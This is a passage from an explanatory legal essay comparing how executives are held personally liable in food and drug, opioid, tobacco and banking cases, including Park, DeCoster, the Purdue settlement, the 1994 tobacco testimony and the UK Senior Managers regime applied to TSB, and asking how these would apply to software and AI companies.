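They appealed, arguing that the Constitution forbids prison for people who neither took part in the violation nor knew about it. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), two of the three judges upheld the sentences, but each of the three gave a different account of the law:

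- Judge Diana Murphy held that Congress could impose a short prison sentence for a food offence without requiring proof of knowledge. The DeCosters were paying for their own failure to prevent the outbreak and not for their employees' acts.
- Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. He read *Park* as requiring negligence before a court could convict an executive for a subordinate's violation.
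- Judge Arlen Beam would have struck down the prison sentences. He pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison, and that the government had identified nobody at Quality Egg who knew that the eggs were contaminated during the months covered by the charges.

Gruender and Beam both thought that imprisoning executives merely for their position would raise serious constitutional problems. The decision therefore gives prosecutors little support for jailing a careful executive whose staff broke the rules, but much more for jailing one who was warned and did too little. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2017.

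There was some precedent for prison sentences. In 1943 another appeal court had upheld a three-month prison sentence for a company president whose firm shipped bad eggs, and in 2011 the trial judge in the Synthes case had rejected a similar constitutional challenge to a nine-month sentence.

### John Kapoor and the Sacklers

Prosecutors who can prove intent have little need for the doctrine, because they can bring more serious charges. John Kapoor founded Insys Therapeutics, which sold a spray containing the opioid fentanyl for cancer patients in severe pain. Insys paid doctors for sham speaking events to get them to prescribe the spray, and lied to insurers about patients' diagnoses. In May 2019 a Boston jury convicted Kapoor and four colleagues of racketeering conspiracy, which means agreeing to run an organisation through a pattern of crimes.

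For this charge, prosecutors had to prove that Kapoor knowingly joined the scheme. Insys's former chief executive and its former head of sales both pleaded guilty and testified against him. Kapoor received five and a half years in prison, more than five times the maximum for a single misdemeanour under the food and drug law.

The Sackler family, who owned Purdue, faced no criminal charges, although the company agreed in 2020 to plead guilty again, over some similar conduct. It admitted paying doctors through a speakers' programme to prescribe its opioids, and telling the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme to keep its drugs off the black market when it did not (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*).

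The U.S. Department of Justice announced at the time that the family would pay $225 million to settle civil claims over cheating government health programmes. The agreement did not protect any individual from prosecution, but prosecutors charged only the company. When Judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue in April 2026, she said that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence". She had previously sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin.

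Owning a drug company does not make someone guilty under *Park*. But several Sacklers had also sat on Purdue's board, and prosecutors could have argued that, as directors, they had the authority to stop the illegal marketing. No court has considered that argument. The absence of charges against the Sacklers therefore does not show that the doctrine covers only executives, or that they did not know what Purdue was doing.

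### How the Sacklers tried to buy protection from lawsuits

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits over opioids. American bankruptcy law can free a company from old debts as part of a reorganisation plan. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, but they wanted similar protection. *Midpage's Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P* (2024), a case summary, reports that they first offered about $4.3 billion and later more. In return, the plan would have ended opioid claims against them, including claims by victims who had not agreed.

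On 27 June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that plan by five votes to four. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Reverses Purdue* explains that Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion held that bankruptcy law does not let a court give people outside the bankruptcy this protection unless those with claims against them consent. The court did not decide whether the Sacklers were liable. It also left open what counts as consent and whether the result would change if a plan paid the claims in full, according to O'Melveny's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P. and the Future of Nonconsensual Third-Party Releases* (2024).

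The family then negotiated a new plan, which took effect on 1 May 2026. It is worth $7.4 billion, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement* (2026). The Sacklers are to pay up to $7 billion of this over 15 years, starting with more than $1.5 billion on the first day and about $1.4 billion more by May 2029. Purdue paid about $900 million.

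The plan protects the Sacklers only from people and governments that agree to it, so those who refuse can still sue. The family is permanently barred from selling opioids in the United States. Purdue's manufacturing has passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, whose board has no connection with Purdue. More than 30 million documents are to become public.

Mulvihill reports that victims who qualify can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each, though some cannot find the old prescriptions they need as proof. Purdue paid Sackler family members about $10.7 billion between 2008 and 2018, nearly half of which the family says went to taxes for the business. The Sacklers are giving up far more money than the three executives did in 2007, but unlike those executives, they have no criminal records.

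### Is it fair to convict someone who did not know?

Critics of the doctrine develop Murphy's point that guilt should be personal. *The Crime of Doing Nothing*, by Gurney, Shapiro and Mays, three lawyers at a firm that defends companies, describes the doctrine as making executives liable for other people's crimes. The business lobby's brief in the egg case, summarised in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*, accepted that the Supreme Court had allowed fines but argued that prison for a strict liability offence was unconstitutional.

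Burger called the duty demanding and "perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. A chief executive can order staff to inspect warehouses and test eggs, which shoppers cannot do themselves. Requiring proof of knowledge would also reward executives who arranged not to hear bad news, a problem the Law Commission identified in England's old test for corporate guilt.

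This reply works well for Park, who had a written warning and the authority to change a failing system, but it is less convincing for a manager who did everything reasonable and still missed a violation. Gurney and colleagues acknowledge that prosecutors traditionally charged executives only if they were personally responsible or had notice of the problem. That restraint has probably spared many blameless managers, but it depends on prosecutors' choices. Gruender's negligence requirement would make much of that restraint a legal rule, and the DeCosters would still have gone to prison under it.

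The doctrine is also vague about who is responsible. Frankfurter thought a definition would do more harm than good, so a manager may learn only at trial that he or she was responsible for fixing a problem. British financial regulation reduces this uncertainty by assigning duties to named managers in advance.

Penalties outside the criminal sentence make the objection stronger. In *DeCoster*, the Eighth Circuit did not require proof of knowledge, partly because the prison term was short and the evidence showed no further civil penalties. The Purdue executives received lighter criminal sentences, but the exclusion could keep them out of their industry for more than a decade. If a small penalty makes conviction without knowledge acceptable, courts should count exclusion as part of the penalty.

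### Why the doctrine has not reached software

The doctrine determines which executives are guilty of a crime that a legislature has already created without requiring a guilty mind. Lawyers call such a crime a public welfare offence. Shipping adulterated or misbranded food or drugs is one, but no federal statute makes releasing dangerous software in general a crime regardless of fault.

Courts are unlikely to extend the doctrine to technology executives on their own. When a criminal statute does not mention the defendant's state of mind, American judges usually presume that Congress meant to require knowledge of the facts that make the conduct illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man had an unregistered rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could do so, even though guns are obviously dangerous. Judges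 make exceptions for some public health laws, depending on the kind of product and the size of the penalty. A prosecutor would struggle to bring an ordinary app within these exceptions without help from Congress.

Existing technology and consumer laws do not provide the missing offence. The ban on deceptive business practices that the FTC used against Amazon's managers leads mainly to civil penalties. Federal product safety law does include crimes, but an officer can be convicted only if they acted knowingly and wilfully. If the chief executive never learned of the fault in the app-controlled heater, *Park* would not help a prosecutor.

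The answer could be different if the company made insulin pumps, because the doctrine applies to products covered by the Act, whether they are software or physical goods. Software that controls a medical device falls under the same Act as Park's warehouse. If a software fault made the pumps adulterated or misbranded, and the chief executive had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, a prosecutor could bring the misdemeanour charge without proving that the executive knew of the violation.

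Congress could extend the doctrine to other software, as some AI proposals would, but naming responsible officers in a statute would not by itself remove the need to prove fault. The Clean Water Act expressly covers "any responsible corporate officer", yet its pollution crimes require at least negligence. Congress would have to specify both who is responsible and that prosecutors need not prove a guilty mind.

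It would also have to define the violation. Inspectors can see mouse droppings in a warehouse, and companies know how to keep rodents out. But almost every large program contains faults, so a law against releasing faulty software would cover nearly the whole industry, and most trials would become arguments about whether the fault could have been prevented. An offence of releasing a product without a required safety test would be closer to *Park*, because a chief executive can make sure the test is done even if nobody can guarantee software without faults.

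## Tobacco: mass harm and almost no personal liability

Cigarettes have killed millions of people, and in 2006 an American judge found that the main manufacturers had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the danger. Yet courts have held almost no tobacco executive personally liable for those deaths.

The doctrine used to convict John Park did not help prosecutors here, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gave the FDA no authority over cigarettes as companies ordinarily sold them. Congress brought tobacco under the Act in 2009. Even now, a cigarette is not adulterated merely because it causes cancer, so an executive who sells ordinary cigarettes within the rules has no violation to prevent. Prosecutors needed another crime to charge the industry's leaders with, and the most promising was lying under oath.

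### The 1994 testimony

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified before a US House subcommittee. Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* lists the witnesses, who included the chief executives of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson. All seven denied under oath that nicotine was addictive, most by saying they did not believe it was. They also denied raising the nicotine in their cigarettes. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard said the data "does not convince me that smoking causes death", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994).

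Secret documents from Brown & Williamson and its British parent, BAT, leaked almost immediately. They suggested that top executives of both companies had known by the early 1960s that nicotine was addictive. The apparent contradiction with the testimony led the Justice Department to open a criminal investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*.

In 1996 the Justice Department widened its perjury inquiry to ask whether executives had systematically misled Congress and government agencies. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry* reported that about a dozen tobacco employees had been ordered to testify before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. The department closed the investigation in 1999 without charging any of the seven executives.

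### How "I believe" affects a perjury charge

The department published no detailed reasons. A popular explanation is that the executives escaped because they said "I believe", and American law does not punish people for their beliefs. Landman (2009) gives this explanation in a post on *Portal Talk:Tobacco*, a discussion page on a website about the industry.

Federal perjury law applies to a witness who wilfully states something important that he or she does not believe to be true. A jury could therefore convict an executive who thought nicotine was addictive but testified that he believed it was not.

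The wording does make the prosecutor's job harder. Medical evidence can disprove a flat statement that nicotine is not addictive, and the prosecutor can then argue that someone in the witness's position must have known it was false. If the witness says only that he believes nicotine is not addictive, the prosecutor needs evidence of what he personally thought, because medical evidence cannot prove that statement false.

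If the chief executive of the heater company told Congress, "I believe our heater is safe," the engineer's warning, which the chief executive had read, would be strong evidence of a lie. The leaked tobacco documents were much weaker evidence against most of the seven executives. They showed what an earlier generation of executives at one group of companies had known three decades before, which proved little about Tisch's beliefs at Lorillard. Thomas Sandefur, the head of Brown & Williamson, was at greater legal risk, but he died in 1996 while the investigation was still open.

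The definition of "addictive" was another obstacle. In 1994 Philip Morris told a government advisory committee that scientists did not agree on a definition of addiction, so whether a substance was addictive was largely a matter of opinion. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of internal Philip Morris documents, the company relied on older criteria that required an addictive drug to intoxicate the user.

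James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds made the same argument to Congress, testifying that cigarettes did not meet the classic definition of addiction because they caused no intoxication. He did not qualify this with "I believe". Under the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Bronston v. United States*, a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads. Prosecutors did not charge Johnston either, so the words "I believe" cannot be the whole explanation for the lack of charges.

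In January 1998 several tobacco chiefs, including Steven Goldstone of RJR Nabisco, accepted under oath that nicotine is addictive and that smoking causes disease, according to Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998) notes that all seven men who had testified in 1994 had left their jobs by then. Their successors' admissions did not prove that the seven had lied.

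### United States v. Philip Morris

In 1999 the government sued the major manufacturers and their trade organisations (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*). It relied on the civil part of the federal racketeering statute. Prosecutors later used the same statute in a criminal case against John Kapoor of Insys. The statute covers individuals as well as companies, but the government did not sue any tobacco executive.

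Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in 2006. She found that the manufacturers had "for decades conspired to deny the health effects of smoking", as D.C. Circuit Judge Sentelle put it in a later appeal. In 2009, in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability but ordered the trade organisations dismissed from the case.

The companies did not have to give up their past profits. California Healthline's *Appeals Court Rejects Potential $280 Billion Penalty in Federal Lawsuit* reports that the government had asked for $280 billion through disgorgement, which takes away what a wrongdoer has gained. In February 2005, the D.C. Circuit ruled this out by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, with Sentelle (2005) writing the opinion. The racketeering statute allows courts to prevent and restrain violations.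 FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* explains that any order therefore had to be "forward looking", whereas disgorgement concerns money already made. Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrections and to stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "mild".

The government would have gained little by suing executives as well. The 2005 ruling would have prevented a court from taking the bonuses they had earned from past sales, and an order about future conduct has little effect on someone who has retired. Their liability would also have been harder to prove, because the government would have had to show what each executive knew and did during his own years in charge, whereas its case against a company could draw on fifty years of documents and statements by many different people.

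### How the settlements protected executives

By the time the federal government sued, most states had already given up their civil claims against tobacco executives. In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the manufacturers, who promised annual payments forever. The Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019) calls it the largest civil settlement in American history.

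Under the definitions in the *Master Settlement Agreement*, published by the California Attorney General, the states released the manufacturers and their officers, directors and employees. The release covers past conduct connected with making and advertising cigarettes, and with research, statements and warnings about them. A state could not later seek civil penalties from a retired chief executive for misleading the public in the 1980s. The manufacturers make all the payments.

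The release covered only civil claims, so it did not stop criminal prosecutions. Smokers also kept the right to sue over their own injuries. In principle, a smoker with lung cancer could have sued an executive, but would have had to prove that the executive personally took part in the deception. Smokers had little reason to try when the companies could pay.

The Canadian settlement goes further because it also ends smokers' own claims. In March 2019, Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld judgments totalling C$13.7 billion with interest against three manufacturers. According to Khan (2025), in *Tobacco companies’ plans of arrangement approved, claims to begin for class action*, the court found that the manufacturers had run a disinformation programme for decades. All three sought creditor protection within weeks of the ruling.

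Chief Justice Geoffrey Morawetz of the Ontario Superior Court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion on 6 March 2025. The tobacco companies are paying it from their cash and from most of their profits over about 20 years. Payments began in late August 2025, according to *Historic Tobacco Industry CCAA Plans Implemented* (2025), a note by Davies, a law firm involved in the case.

In exchange, the claimants gave up all tobacco claims against the companies and their directors, including claims of misrepresentation, breach of duty and fraud (Morawetz, 2025, *Imperial Tobacco Canada Limited*). Under section 5.1 of Justice Canada's *Companies' Creditors Arrangement Act* (1985), a rescue plan cannot normally cancel claims that directors misled creditors or acted wrongfully, so the settlement required the claimants to sign separate contracts giving up those claims.

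Morawetz reasoned that the companies' officers and directors had been integral to the insolvency proceedings, and that the settlement depended on the releases. This is a good reason to protect the people who negotiated the deal, but a weaker one for protecting those who ran the companies during the deception.

The US Supreme Court had refused to give the Sacklers similar protection from opioid victims who did not agree to it. The Canadian release binds smokers throughout the country, whether or not they each agreed, although a court-appointed lawyer represented those outside the Quebec cases. Canadian courts do not always approve such releases. A law firm's note on Mondaq contrasts the tobacco case with that of Lion Electric, a maker of electric school buses. A Quebec court refused to free Lion's directors and officers from shareholders' class actions because the claims looked serious and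 the company's rescue did not depend on the release.

### Prison for smuggling cigarettes

Some tobacco managers did face criminal charges, but for smuggling. Canada raised tobacco taxes sharply in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Manufacturers sold Canadian brands untaxed to traders in the United States, and smugglers took them back into Canada through Akwesasne, a Mohawk reserve that straddles the border.

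R.J. Reynolds's Canadian business handled much of its share of this trade through Northern Brands International, a sister company in North Carolina with two employees and a secretary. *Tobacco insider talks*, a 1999 investigation by the Montreal Gazette, reported that the black market came to supply almost 60% of the Canadian company's net profits.

Northern Brands pleaded guilty in December 1998 to helping customers evade more than $2.5 million in US taxes. It had told customs officers that 26 loads of cigarettes were going to Estonia or Russia, but they were sold in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *R.J. Reynolds Affiliate Pleads Guilty, Pays $15 Million in Criminal Fines* (1998).

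Leslie Thompson, its sales director, pleaded guilty the next year to laundering $72 million from smuggling, and a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison. Court officials said he was the first tobacco executive imprisoned in the United States for his conduct in marketing cigarettes, according to the Associated Press' *Canada Claims Tobacco Co. Smuggling*. Two sales managers at Brown & Williamson also pleaded guilty in a smuggling case, according to *Canada's cigarette smuggling corridor* by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

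As in the Super Micro server case, prosecutors did not have to prove that the goods had hurt anyone. They also did not have to prove what Thompson believed about nicotine. They could compare a customs declaration with where the cigarettes went and trace the payments.

Even so, prosecutors were slow to hold top executives responsible for smuggling. Thompson told The Gazette that his superiors had directed the trade and that a company lawyer had called it a grey area. Goldstone, who ran the parent company, suggested to shareholders that dishonest employees were to blame. The newspaper obtained documents supporting Thompson's account, but in December 1999 he was still the only Reynolds executive prosecutors had charged over smuggling. Canadian police charged several others in 2003. Two other manufacturers, Imperial and Rothmans, pleaded guilty in 2008 and agreed to pay C$1.15 billion, according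 to the Center for Public Integrity.

### Are social media and AI companies like tobacco companies?

Social media and AI companies resemble the tobacco industry in some ways, as critics often point out. Meta is accused of reassuring the public while its own research pointed to harm, and Florida accuses OpenAI of promising safety after rushing its tests. Their products, like cigarettes, are legal to sell. The outcomes for executives have also been similar so far. The 2026 social media verdicts were against companies alone, and the FTC released Facebook's officers from claims much as the states released tobacco executives.

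The comparison between tobacco and technology is weakest on causation. Under the Canadian settlement, a person who smoked at least 87,600 cigarettes (20 a day for 12 years) and later developed lung cancer, throat cancer or severe emphysema does not have to prove that smoking caused the disease. Nobody could yet write a similar rule for hours spent on Instagram or ChatGPT, because depression and suicide have many causes and the evidence about these products is far less settled.

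In some ways, technology executives may be easier to hold liable than tobacco executives were. Cigarettes are deadly when used as intended, and tobacco executives could have told the truth about them but could not have made them safe. A company can redesign a social media app or chatbot, so a plaintiff can point to a particular decision, such as allowing a camera filter or cutting a test short, and ask who made it.

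Technology products can also cause harm much sooner than tobacco does. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, so the executives who denied the risk may have retired or died by then. Adam Raine died less than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Sam Altman still runs the company. If a technology executive told Congress "I believe our product is safe", prosecutors would again have to prove what that person believed. But they might have messages the executive had read the same week, which prosecutors lacked for most of the seven tobacco executives.

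## Finance: duties assigned to named managers

Most senior bankers escaped personal punishment for the financial crisis their industry caused in 2008, just as most tobacco executives did for the harm their industry caused. Britain responded with a law that, since 2016, has required senior bankers to accept written responsibility for particular parts of the business. A regulator can fine or ban them if they do not take reasonable steps to keep those parts within the rules. Lawyers call this kind of law a senior manager regime. The case under the British regime that is most relevant to technology concerns a bank's failed computer upgrade.

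### Prosecutions after the 2008 crisis

US authorities recovered nearly $200 billion in damages and fines over the crisis but convicted no senior banker, according to Sturc's *The Financial Crisis on Trial* (2021), a study of the court records. However, SIGTARP (2023), the watchdog for the US bank bailout, reported that its investigations had led to prison sentences for 325 people, including 75 bankers.

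These bankers mostly worked at smaller institutions. In *The Rise of Corporate Impunity*, ProPublica found that only one investment banker, Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, had gone to prison over the crisis. He had helped hide losses on mortgage securities and was "several rungs from the corporate suite".

Eric Holder, the US attorney general at the time, later said "We simply didn't have the proof", according to Marketplace's *Why no CEO went to jail after the financial crisis*. Lenders made the bad mortgages, banks packaged them into securities, and other institutions bought them on the advice of their own experts, so it was hard to show that any one senior person had meant to deceive anyone. Many bankers also believed that house prices would keep rising, and being sincerely mistaken about that was not fraud. In Axios' *The financial crisis executives who got away* (2018), the former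 prosecutor Kevin Puvalowski blamed the crisis on weak regulation and unwise decisions that were not necessarily illegal.

The Justice Department brought only one criminal case against Wall Street executives. It charged two hedge fund managers at the bank Bear Stearns, and a jury acquitted both. Sturc compared their trial with four civil ones. Jurors sympathised with defendants who had made hasty decisions in a panic, and they cleared a Citigroup employee whom they saw as a scapegoat for others the government had not charged. The government won two of the five trials, but an appeal court later overturned one of those verdicts.

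Prosecutors might have won more convictions with more money and different targets. Congress authorised $165 million for mortgage fraud investigations in 2010 and 2011 but provided only $54 million. Senior bankers may therefore have committed crimes despite the lack of convictions.

The British record was no better. The Serious Fraud Office's *Barclays PLC and Qatar Holding LLC* describes the Barclays case as the first British trial of bank executives for misconduct during the crisis. The case ended in acquittals, and the judge stopped the prosecution of John Varley, the former chief executive, for lack of evidence. The law firm Fieldfisher's *Another blow for the SFO* calls Varley the only chief executive of a large bank to face prosecution after the crisis, which is true only of Britain. Courts in Iceland and Ireland sent bank chiefs to prison.

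Regulators also struggled to punish individuals. They took no action against Fred Goodwin, who had led Royal Bank of Scotland until the government rescued it, because they concluded that his bad decisions had not broken their rules. In its final report, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) complained that top bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The government accepted its main recommendations within three weeks, as Jennings-Mares (2013) explains in *Changing Banking for Good or for Better?*

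### How the UK regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. The regime works in four steps:

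1. **Approval.** Before someone takes a designated senior job, such as chief executive or head of technology, the firm must check that the person is honest and competent and get a regulator's approval.
2. **Statement of responsibilities.** The firm gives the regulator a document listing what the manager is in charge of. Banks and other large firms also keep a map of how all their managers' responsibilities fit together, which should leave no important activity without an owner.
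3. **Conduct rules.** The manager must follow a short set of rules. One of them, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, requires reasonable steps to ensure that the manager's part of the business complies with regulation.
4. **Duty of responsibility.** If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of the activity concerned for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

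To use the duty of responsibility, the regulator must prove on the balance of probabilities that the firm broke a requirement, that the person was a senior manager at the time, that he or she was responsible for the activity, and that he or she did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament's original version, passed in 2013, required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably. After the industry objected, Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulators in 2016.

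A regulator can fine the manager with no fixed upper limit, publicly criticize them, restrict or withdraw their approval, or ban them from working in finance. The manager can take the case to an independent tribunal. The firm is not allowed to pay the fine, and nobody is allowed to insure against it.

"Senior manager" has a narrower meaning here than in section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, because it covers only people in jobs the regulators have designated.

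Suppose the heater company were subject to a similar law and its head of engineering had accepted responsibility for software safety. If the engineer's warning had stopped at a product manager, neither the head of engineering nor the chief executive would have known of the fault. A regulator could still ask the head of engineering what system there was for passing such warnings up. Having no system would be strong evidence that the head of engineering had not taken reasonable steps, but a good system that failed once might be a defence. This test is close to the negligence standard that Judge Gruender found in *Park*, except that managers know in advance which failures they may have to answer for.

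### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The parliamentary commission also wanted prison for senior bankers guilty of reckless misconduct, as the Association of Corporate Treasurers reported at the time. Section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 created a narrower crime, which has applied since March 2016. It carries up to seven years in prison and an unlimited fine. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that:

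- a senior manager took or agreed to a decision about how the bank did business, or failed to take available steps to prevent it;
- the manager knew at the time that the decision might cause the bank to fail;
- the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position; and
- the decision did cause the bank to fail.

Under the first element, a manager who merely agreed with colleagues can be guilty, so collective decision-making is no excuse. The other three elements make a conviction difficult. Banks rarely fail, and when one does, a defendant can blame the economy, a panic among depositors or someone else's decision. Prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone with this crime, and they cannot use it for decisions made before 2016.

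It also does not cover serious harm if the bank survives. TSB survived after locking customers out of their accounts in 2018, so the regulators had to rely on their own rules.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB was a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. It had once belonged to Lloyds Banking Group and still rented Lloyds' computer systems when the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for it in 2015. Sabadell wanted to save money by moving TSB to a British version of its own platform. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, to build and run it.

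Carlos Abarca became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015. He had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so he had to supervise a supplier he used to run. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), his written responsibilities included designing and managing the migration and overseeing TSB's relationship with SABIS. TSB's register of major risks also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

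TSB moved most of its systems and data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in all 550 branches. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve. TSB could not realistically return to the Lloyds system, so the checks before the move were especially important.

SABIS itself depended on 85 other suppliers, four of which it considered critical. On 5 April it wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and one critical supplier did not confirm that it was ready until 10 April. Three of the four confirmations contained caveats about tests or tasks still to be done.

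Abarca then gave TSB's board a written assurance that SABIS was prepared, adding: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board did not receive SABIS's letter. The PRA found that he had failed to:

- check whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' promises, or ask for updated confirmations before the board's decision on 18 April;
- make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after faults in services that had already moved to the new platform, including mobile banking and cash machines; and
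- consider what those faults implied about SABIS's ability to run everything else.

The regulator concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job and breached Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2. It did not find him dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing an earlier migration date. He had relied on a supplier's assurances without checking them, much as John Park relied on his staff to deal with the rats. The PRA's guidance had already given poor monitoring of an outside supplier as an example of what could make a manager liable.

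The PRA first set Abarca's fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000 from TSB. It took off 30% because he settled early, leaving £81,620, or between five and six weeks' pay. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million in December 2022, almost 600 times as much. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023) lists £29.75 million of that for the FCA and £18.9 million for the PRA.

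Abarca's fine was small for such a large failure, but it is hard to think of another ground of liability that would have applied to him. He had not deceived anyone, and a customer suing him would have struggled to show that he personally owed a duty to each of TSB's millions of account holders. The PRA could identify him from TSB's own documents and judge him by what a competent chief information officer would have checked. In the Amazon Prime case, by contrast, the FTC had to ask the company who was responsible for the decisions.

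The case also shows a weakness of assigning duties to one person. TSB's whole executive committee had responsibilities for the migration, its board oversaw the project, and outside consultants produced more than 40 reports. The PRA found failings by the bank beyond Abarca's own, but he appears to be the only individual regulators fined.

### Wells Fargo without a senior manager regime

The United States has no equivalent of the British regime, but its bank regulators can impose heavier personal penalties. Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. Soon after the scandal became national news in September 2016, the chief executive, John Stumpf, left, as did Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch banking business where it happened.

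| | John Stumpf | Carrie Tolstedt |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty from the bank regulator | $17.5 million (2020) | $17 million (2023) |
| Penalty from the SEC | $2.5 million | $3 million, plus about $1.9 million in gains and interest |
| Pay cancelled or taken back by the bank | About $69 million | About $67 million |
| Banned from banking | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal case | No charge | Guilty plea to obstructing a bank examination |

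To ban a banker without his or her agreement, the bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, must prove three things: misconduct, such as unsafe banking; resulting harm to the bank or its depositors, or a gain for the banker; and either personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. That is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable steps. Both executives settled with the regulator, so no court tested its case against them.

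Tolstedt, like Joe Sullivan at Uber, was convicted for hiding information from regulators, not for the false accounts. A 2015 report for the board, which the bank's examiners also read, left out how many employees had been dismissed or had resigned over improper sales. It also omitted that the bank had investigated only a small share of suspicious activity. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison, but in September 2023 a judge sentenced her to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $100,000 fine.

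The American penalties were far larger than Abarca's, even allowing for the executives' higher pay, but they followed years of misconduct towards customers, whereas his followed one badly supervised project. The British regime also took longer. Abarca was fined five years after the migration, while Stumpf accepted his ban less than four years after the scandal broke.

### What the regime has achieved

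Regulators and many firms think the regime has improved behaviour. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individuals' conduct. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says the regime has been widely praised and that regulators abroad have copied it. This evidence is encouraging but weak. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey could not show how individuals would have behaved without the regime.

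There have been few public penalties. The law firm Macfarlanes reported in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. The firm expected more fines within two years. An open investigation is not proof of wrongdoing, and many end without action.

The regulators have also penalised a chief executive for his own acts. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley of Barclays about £642,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague. The FCA later decided to ban him for letting Barclays mislead the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and set the accompanying fine at £1.1 million. The FCA could have pursued either case without a map of managers' responsibilities.

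Even Abarca's case did not test the duty of responsibility, because the PRA relied on the conduct rule and on his own assurance to the board. Macfarlanes wondered whether regulators would go as far as holding a manager liable for misconduct by subordinates. A small number of penalties could mean that managers now take more care, or that regulators find the cases too slow and difficult. We can't tell from the number of penalties which explanation is right, and the wider evidence on deterrence comes from many industries.

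### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Critics in the industry mainly object to the paperwork. The regime also covers less senior staff who could seriously harm customers or the firm, and each firm must certify every year that these people are fit for their jobs. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government's response to a 2025 consultation, reported that large firms carried out thousands of these assessments a year and that several respondents considered the certificate a formality. Some firms also told HM Treasury that personal accountability put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. Most respondents were financial firms or their trade bodies, so their support for lighter rules is unsurprising.

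The government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. The first changes took effect in April 2026. A firm that needs a temporary senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval, rather than to obtain it, and the person can do the job until the regulator decides. The law firm HFW (2026) notes that the conduct rules for senior managers apply to that person in the meantime.

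On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed larger changes. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects them to save firms about £230 million a year. For some senior jobs, firms would make their own checks and merely notify the regulator of the appointment. The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could be appointed.

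The reforms would weaken the checks made before an appointment more than the penalties available afterwards. Managers appointed by notification would still be subject to the conduct rules and the duty of responsibility. The government also plans to remove the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the statute and let the regulators set their own. This could matter more than it appears to, because a vague or outdated statement would make it harder to prove who was in charge. A minority of respondents raised a similar concern.

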